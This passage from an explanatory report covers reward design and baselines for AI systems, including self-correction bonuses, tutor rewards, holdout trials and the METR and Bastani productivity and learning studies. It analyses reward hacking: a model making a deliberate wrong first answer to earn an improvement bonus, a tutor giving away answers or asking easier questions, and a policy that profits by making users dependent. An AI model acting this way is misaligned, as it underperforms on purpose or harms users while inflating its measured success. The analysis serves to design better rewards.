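They then trained teams of two agents, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and five training runs per method. On 500 competition maths problems, C3 reached 82.8%, compared with 74.5% for a method that gave both agents the same team score and 69.3% for one that predicted values. On easier school problems, C3 and the shared-score method both reached 93.4%. The advantage was smaller in a second test that allowed longer answers, where C3 improved on the untrained team by 2.3 points and value prediction by 1.2.

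Ranking the first agent's messages was much harder in long chains. The correlation between rankings from two halves of the continuations was 0.64 with two agents and 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first message made little difference to the final answer, so there was little effect to reward.

### Rewarding a better second answer

A developer may want a model to notice and correct its own mistakes. Rewarding the model by the second answer's score minus the first answer's encourages this, but it also rewards a bad first answer.

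| First answer | Second answer | Reward for improvement only | Reward for the second answer plus improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

Both rewards are highest when a wrong answer precedes a right one. A model that can already solve the problem therefore has a reason to make a deliberate mistake first. Rewarding the first answer as well does not always remove this incentive. If r₁ and r₂ are the scores and the improvement bonus has weight α, the total is

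r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂.

With α above 1, a correct first answer lowers the total.

The developer could credit the bonus only to the second answer, which removes the incentive to start badly. The first answer is already fixed by then, so subtracting its score does not change the average update, for the same reason that subtracting a state's value does not. The bonus therefore adds no separate incentive to improve, and only gives the second answer's score more weight and perhaps reduces noise.

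SCoRe, a method from *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), protects the first answer in two stages. The first stage trains the model to improve its second answer and penalises it if its first answers move away from the original model's. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for improvement. SCoRe is also meant to prevent the opposite failure, in which a model gives its best answer first and then never changes it.

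They tested SCoRe on competition maths problems with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

| | Original model | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer correct | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

The first answers improved, so the model did not get its bonus by making them worse. The change from the first answer to the second went from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers.

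*Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) combines a repair bonus with a group average. The model writes a solution, then up to three others that look for mistakes in it. A solution earns one reward for being correct and another for repairing an error in the original. If each reward is 1 and two later solutions repair a wrong original, the scores are 0, 2 and 2, with an average of 1.33. Relative to that average, the original gets −1.33 and each repair gets +0.67, so the bonus does not reward the wrong solution that made it possible.

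The evidence that this method improves reasoning is weak. Parab's abstract reports gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, but the detailed results on school maths problems show gains of only 0.2 to 2.7 points.

### Rewarding a tutor for a student's improvement

The same kind of comparison can train a model to help someone else. For example, a developer can reward a model that tutors for how much a student's score improves after a lesson. If the developer compares several lessons for the same student and problem, the starting score cancels out, so rewarding the final score has the same effect.

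Such a reward can favour a tutor that gives away the answer. Suppose a student can solve 20% of the problems of a certain kind.

| Lesson | Success on the problem from the lesson | Success on a new problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| The tutor gives the answer | 100% | 20% |
| The tutor explains the method | 60% | 50% |

Giving the answer looks best if we test the student on the same problem, with an improvement of 80 points instead of 40, but the explanation looks better if we test on a new problem.

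Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor through conversations with a simulated student. Its reward was based on how often the student solved the problem afterwards, with a deduction if other language models judged that the tutor had revealed the solution or taught badly. The tutor performed about as well as larger commercial models. A larger deduction improved the teaching but somewhat lowered the student's success rate, so the result depends on how the developer weighs the two.

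*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores a tutor's individual messages instead of whole lessons. A model of the student predicts how likely the student is to reply correctly to each possible message, and another language model judges the message's teaching quality. Training on these scores raised the predicted chance of a correct reply. But a tutor could also raise that chance by asking easier questions, so a correct reply is weaker evidence of learning than success on a new problem.

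A simulated student may already know the material and only be pretending to be a beginner. Its score can then rise because the conversation prompts it to stop pretending, and a tutor trained on that score may learn phrases that have this effect instead of learning to explain. Trials with human students are needed to rule this out. A tutor that sets the first test could also lower the starting score by making the test unusually hard, so the developer should choose both tests and give the first one before the tutor says anything.

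## Keeping a valid baseline after deployment

The effect of a tutor or an app can change after launch even if the software stays the same. People learn from it, come to depend on it, tire of it or refuse to work without it, which changes what they would do if they didn't have it. A comparison made at launch can therefore give the wrong reward a few months later.

### When users get worse at working alone

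*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) tested two AI assistants on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Both assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT Base was an ordinary chat window. GPT Tutor's prompt contained the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. A third group of students had only their books and notes.

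The trial assigned whole classes to a condition and ran four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with the help their condition allowed, and then everyone sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems without any help. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
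|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only, average score | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base, difference | +0.137 (+48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| GPT Tutor, difference | +0.361 (+127%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

An effect reward based on practice scores would rank both assistants above no assistant. But on the exam, GPT Base lowered scores and GPT Tutor made no detectable difference. Based on the standard errors, the loss from GPT Base could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.10, and any loss from GPT Tutor was probably below 0.03.

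The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. But the exam losses were not detectably larger on problems where it made more errors of logic. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse mainly because they had used the assistant as a crutch. The exam came right after practice, so the trial does not show how long the loss lasts.

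Access to AI does not always have this effect. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, 210 undergraduates studied a new topic and wrote an essay about it, and a random half of them had access to ordinary ChatGPT. The students with access scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and the gain was about as large a week later. They had mostly asked for explanations, and only 16% had used AI to draft text. They also broke the test's rules more often, which may have inflated their scores. In a trial with 334 university students, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations, and unrestricted access worked better than access that required students to read on their own first. By contrast, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence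 and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had used AI on reading problems solved 76% of later ones without it, while people who had never had AI solved 89%. Because the results differ, a developer has to test the system in question.

### Holdout and withdrawal

A permanent holdout is a randomly chosen group that never gets the system. Randomised withdrawal takes the system away from a random sample of people who already use it. If the system changes its users, the two designs produce different estimates of its effect. Suppose a company introduces an assistant and compares three groups of workers a year later.

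| Group | Tasks per day |
|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 10 |
| Have used it for a year | 12 |
| Used it for a year and have just lost it | 8 |

The assistant adds 2 tasks a day compared with the holdout, but 4 compared with the withdrawal group, because its users have become worse at working alone. If their unaided output fell further, to 6 tasks a day, the withdrawal estimate would rise from 4 to 6 even though nobody got more done. A policy rewarded this way would earn more reward by making people dependent, another case of a policy worsening its own baseline. The reward should therefore be measured against the holdout.

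The withdrawal group is still useful, because comparing it with the holdout shows the lasting change in users, here a loss of 2 tasks a day. The group also shows how the company would cope with an outage. Some of the drop may only reflect the disruption of changing tools, so the company should follow the group for several weeks to see whether output recovers.

A small holdout can give a precise enough estimate for a large service. If the service has a million users and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, holding out 1% of users gives an estimate of the average effect with a standard error of about 0.01. At a company with 200 staff, a 1% holdout would contain two people, too few for a useful estimate.

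A holdout also becomes a worse baseline over time. Some people leave it, perhaps because they lack the system, and those who stay are no longer comparable with the users. The developer should keep counting everyone in their randomly assigned group, including people who have left, if it can still measure their outcomes. Other people in the holdout find a substitute. If the system lets each user complete 10 more tasks a month and a fifth of the holdout gets an equally good system elsewhere, the measured difference is only 8. That correctly measures what this product adds when competitors exist, but it understates the effect of AI assistance as a whole on people. A holdout drawn at launch also excludes people who join later, so the developer has to assign a share of new users to it as they arrive.

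### When people misjudge the benefit

Asking users how much a system helps them is easier than maintaining a holdout, but their answers can be wrong. In the Turkish trial, the students with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam when they had not. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that self-reports are the most common evidence on developers' productivity.

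Software developers made a similar mistake in a trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

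| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers believed it had taken 80. A reward based on their reports would have had the wrong sign. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but the gap between belief and measurement is large. The trial covers tools from the first half of 2025 and developers who knew their code very well, and its slowdown is weak evidence about the far more capable agents of late 2026.

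A developer who has to rely on a survey can at least ask how much AI increases the value of people's work, not just their speed. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them 3 times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their employer, depending on the wording. Part of the difference probably comes from work that people do only because AI makes it quick. For example, a researcher may build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days without AI but hardly matters to the project. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR recommends asking about value and asking managers too, but neither step shows whether the answers are true.

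### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% confidence interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the new ones (−15% to +9%). METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had withheld tasks that they did not want to risk having to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

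To see how this hides an effect, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. With AI, five take 54 minutes each and the other five take 24 minutes each.

| Tasks submitted to the trial | Measured change in time |
|---|---|
| All ten | −35% |
| All but three of those where AI helps most | −24% |
| Only the five where AI helps least | −10% |

Each figure is correct for the tasks submitted, but randomising among those tasks cannot recover the missing ones. The real data contain a hint of this pattern. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The problem had already begun in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back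 important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

Developers also left some tasks unfinished after the coin flip, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. If developers abandon the hardest tasks in that group, the ones they finish are easier than average, and working without AI looks faster than it is. Task times were also unreliable when developers used agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent ran.

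METR lists several ways to repair the design, all of which give something up:

- Shorter trials with higher pay should persuade more people to comply, but they cannot detect slow changes.
- Giving everyone the same fixed tasks stops them from choosing, but the tasks may not resemble their real work.
- Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI prevents selection between tasks. It puts even more people off joining, and it needs a larger sample.

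METR's survey report also suggests asking people how much money they would accept to give up their AI tools for a month, then actually taking the tools away with some probability. This would produce a randomised withdrawal group and give people a reason to answer carefully. It could be expensive. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep the tools for that month, though METR considers this weak evidence. At that rate, compensating 100 people who earn $10,000 a month would cost $290,000. The cost is likely to rise as AI improves, because working without it will be slower compared with what people are used to.

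### Baselines without a control group

Once a whole organisation has adopted a system, the only comparison left may be with the organisation's own past. METR used this approach in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, after eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), staff who used the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

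The two figures measure different things, since one person's output can rise much faster than a company's progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence. One weakness of the 1.9 estimate is that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Comparing progress with a past trend also can't separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is a very uncertain judgement.

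Another substitute is a model's estimate of the missing outcome. METR (2026) had a language model read records of people working with coding agents and estimate how long the same work would have taken by hand. On average, its estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates. If AI saves 30% of the time on a task, the time without it is only 1.4 times the time with it, so errors of that size would be much larger than the effect on any one task. Averaging over thousands of tasks would remove random errors but not a tendency to overestimate, which the human estimates may share.

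### When the effect changes over time

People can get used to a message, so that it affects them less each time. Repeated messages can also do harm that appears only later. Suppose a fitness app sends users a reminder every day but skips a few days at random to measure the effect, as an action-centred bandit would. It also has a holdout group that never gets reminders. The table shows average workouts per person, with the rate on each kind of day expressed per week.

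| Week | Holdout | Users, days with a reminder | Users, days without | Immediate effect | Effect relative to the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | +0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 | +0.5 | −0.4 |

The immediate effect shrinks as users habituate but stays positive, so a policy rewarded for it would keep sending reminders. Meanwhile, users get used to exercising only when prompted, and they exercise less on days without a reminder. By the fourth week they do 2.6 workouts even when they get a reminder, which is fewer than the holdout does with none. Comparing the randomised days correctly measures a reminder's effect on the day it is sent, but it misses the harm done by the previous month's reminders because that harm affects days with and without a reminder.

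Even with the holdout, a designer who looked only at the total so far would reach the wrong conclusion. Over the four weeks, the reminders add about one workout per person because the early gains outweigh the later loss. If the loss stays at 0.4 workouts a week, the total turns negative during the seventh week.

The app could reward the policy for the difference from the holdout at the end of a longer period, but each result would take months and wouldn't show which reminders caused it. Zhang and colleagues mention the compromise of adding a term to a bandit's reward for an action's effect on later outcomes. Each week of reminders here lowers the later rate by 0.3 workouts a week, or about 0.043 per reminder. A reminder adds at most 0.9/7, or about 0.13 workouts, on the day, so it does more harm than good if the loss lasts longer than three weeks. The developers don't know at launch how long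 the loss will last, so they have to estimate the term from a holdout and keep revising it.

Trials of complete programmes avoid the problem by comparing people over the whole period. Zhang and colleagues describe a planned trial of Oralytics, the toothbrushing app, that would randomly assign people to ordinary dental care with or without the app and its bandit, then compare their overall dental health at the end. This would measure the app's total effect on dental health over the trial, including the effect of any habituation, but could not show which messages helped.

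Follow-up extends the comparison beyond the period of use. Contractor and Reyes, for example, brought students back after a week. More people drop out as the delay grows, and if dissatisfied users are more likely to drop out, the remaining group will look better than it should. The developer may also have replaced the system by the time a year's results arrive.

### Switching whole groups or periods

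A developer can capture spillovers between colleagues by switching a system on and off for a whole workplace, or for everyone in alternate weeks. This also makes refusal less likely, because nobody has to watch a colleague use a tool they can't have.

But effects that outlast a period distort the comparison. In the fitness example, a developer who had the app send reminders for four weeks and then stop would compare 2.6 workouts with 2.1 and measure a gain of 0.5, though the true effect in that week is a loss of 0.4. Waiting after each switch before measuring helps if habits recover in days. But lost skills may take months to return, and an idea that someone learned from the system never goes away. In these cases the developer should compare separate groups of people and keep each group in one condition.

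Assigning whole groups instead of individuals makes the estimate less precise, because the outcomes of people in the same group are correlated. Bastani and colleagues accounted for this by clustering their standard errors by class. With only four or five workplaces, a change of manager at one of them could produce the whole difference in outcomes.

### Outcomes that nobody records

A valid control group does not help if the data don't record the harm. An assistant that drafts angry letters may please its users but upset the recipients, who have no account and give no ratings. Similarly, Dream11's reward had no term for its users' losses.

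Sometimes the log records a step towards the outcome instead of the outcome itself. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output. The inference assumes that a line of code is as valuable as before, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Two other studies give reason for caution. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* (2026) describes a study of more than 700 companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After companies introduced AI agents, lines of code rose by 30%, but the rate at which teams completed planned tasks did not change significantly. Changes also took 49% longer to get through review, a delay that a log of each author's output would not show. IT Brew's *Do AI coding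 tools actually make developers more productive?* reports a study by researchers at MIT and Wharton, which found that agents working alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% and software releases by 20%.

The remedy is to follow the outcome further and collect data from people who don't use the system. A company could survey people who received letters from both the treated and holdout groups, or ask reviewers how they spent their week. It has to choose whom to ask in advance, and it will miss harms it didn't think of. Rare harms are especially hard to rule out. If a survey of 3,000 recipients finds no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which could mean a thousand people for a service with a million users. Complaints and incident reports can reveal such cases, but they can't show how often the same thing happens without the system, so they are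 better used as a reason to stop and investigate than as a term in the reward.

### When withholding the system is wrong or impossible

It is hard to justify withholding a system from some people to improve a reward estimate when there is already good evidence that the system prevents serious harm. A tool that warns doctors of dangerous drug combinations is one example. Taking a system away can also be worse than never offering it. Someone with a disability who has organised daily life around an assistant may be in danger without it, even if the developer offers compensation.

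When the benefit is in doubt, withholding the system from a control group can be the more ethical choice. Judging by the exam results, a school that gave every student GPT Base would have harmed them all. A control group protects its members if the system turns out to be harmful, and the comparison lets the developer detect the harm and stop. The developer should decide beforehand what result would end the trial, and tell participants enough to let them refuse. Volunteers may differ from everyone else, so asking for consent can limit how far the results apply. The developer should still ask, and interpret the results with that limit in mind.

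If a developer can't supply everyone at once, it can choose who goes first by lottery. Suppose a health service introduces a system at one of its twelve clinics each month, in random order. The clinics still waiting serve as the control group, and no patient goes without anything the service could have provided. But the last clinic joins after a year, so the design cannot measure an effect that takes two years to appear.

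The developer can also give the control group the best existing treatment or the previous version of the system. This is often the only acceptable comparison in medicine, and it is the right one for choosing between two versions, but it does not reveal harm that both versions share. If the old and new assistants each lower unaided exam scores by 0.05, the difference between their effects is zero.

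Some systems leave no unaffected group to compare against. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, and a navigation app that most drivers use changes the traffic for the rest. The baseline then has to come from records made before the launch, places the system hasn't reached, or estimates from a model, with the weaknesses described above. A holdout is therefore best created before the launch, while some people have never used the system and don't yet mind going without it.
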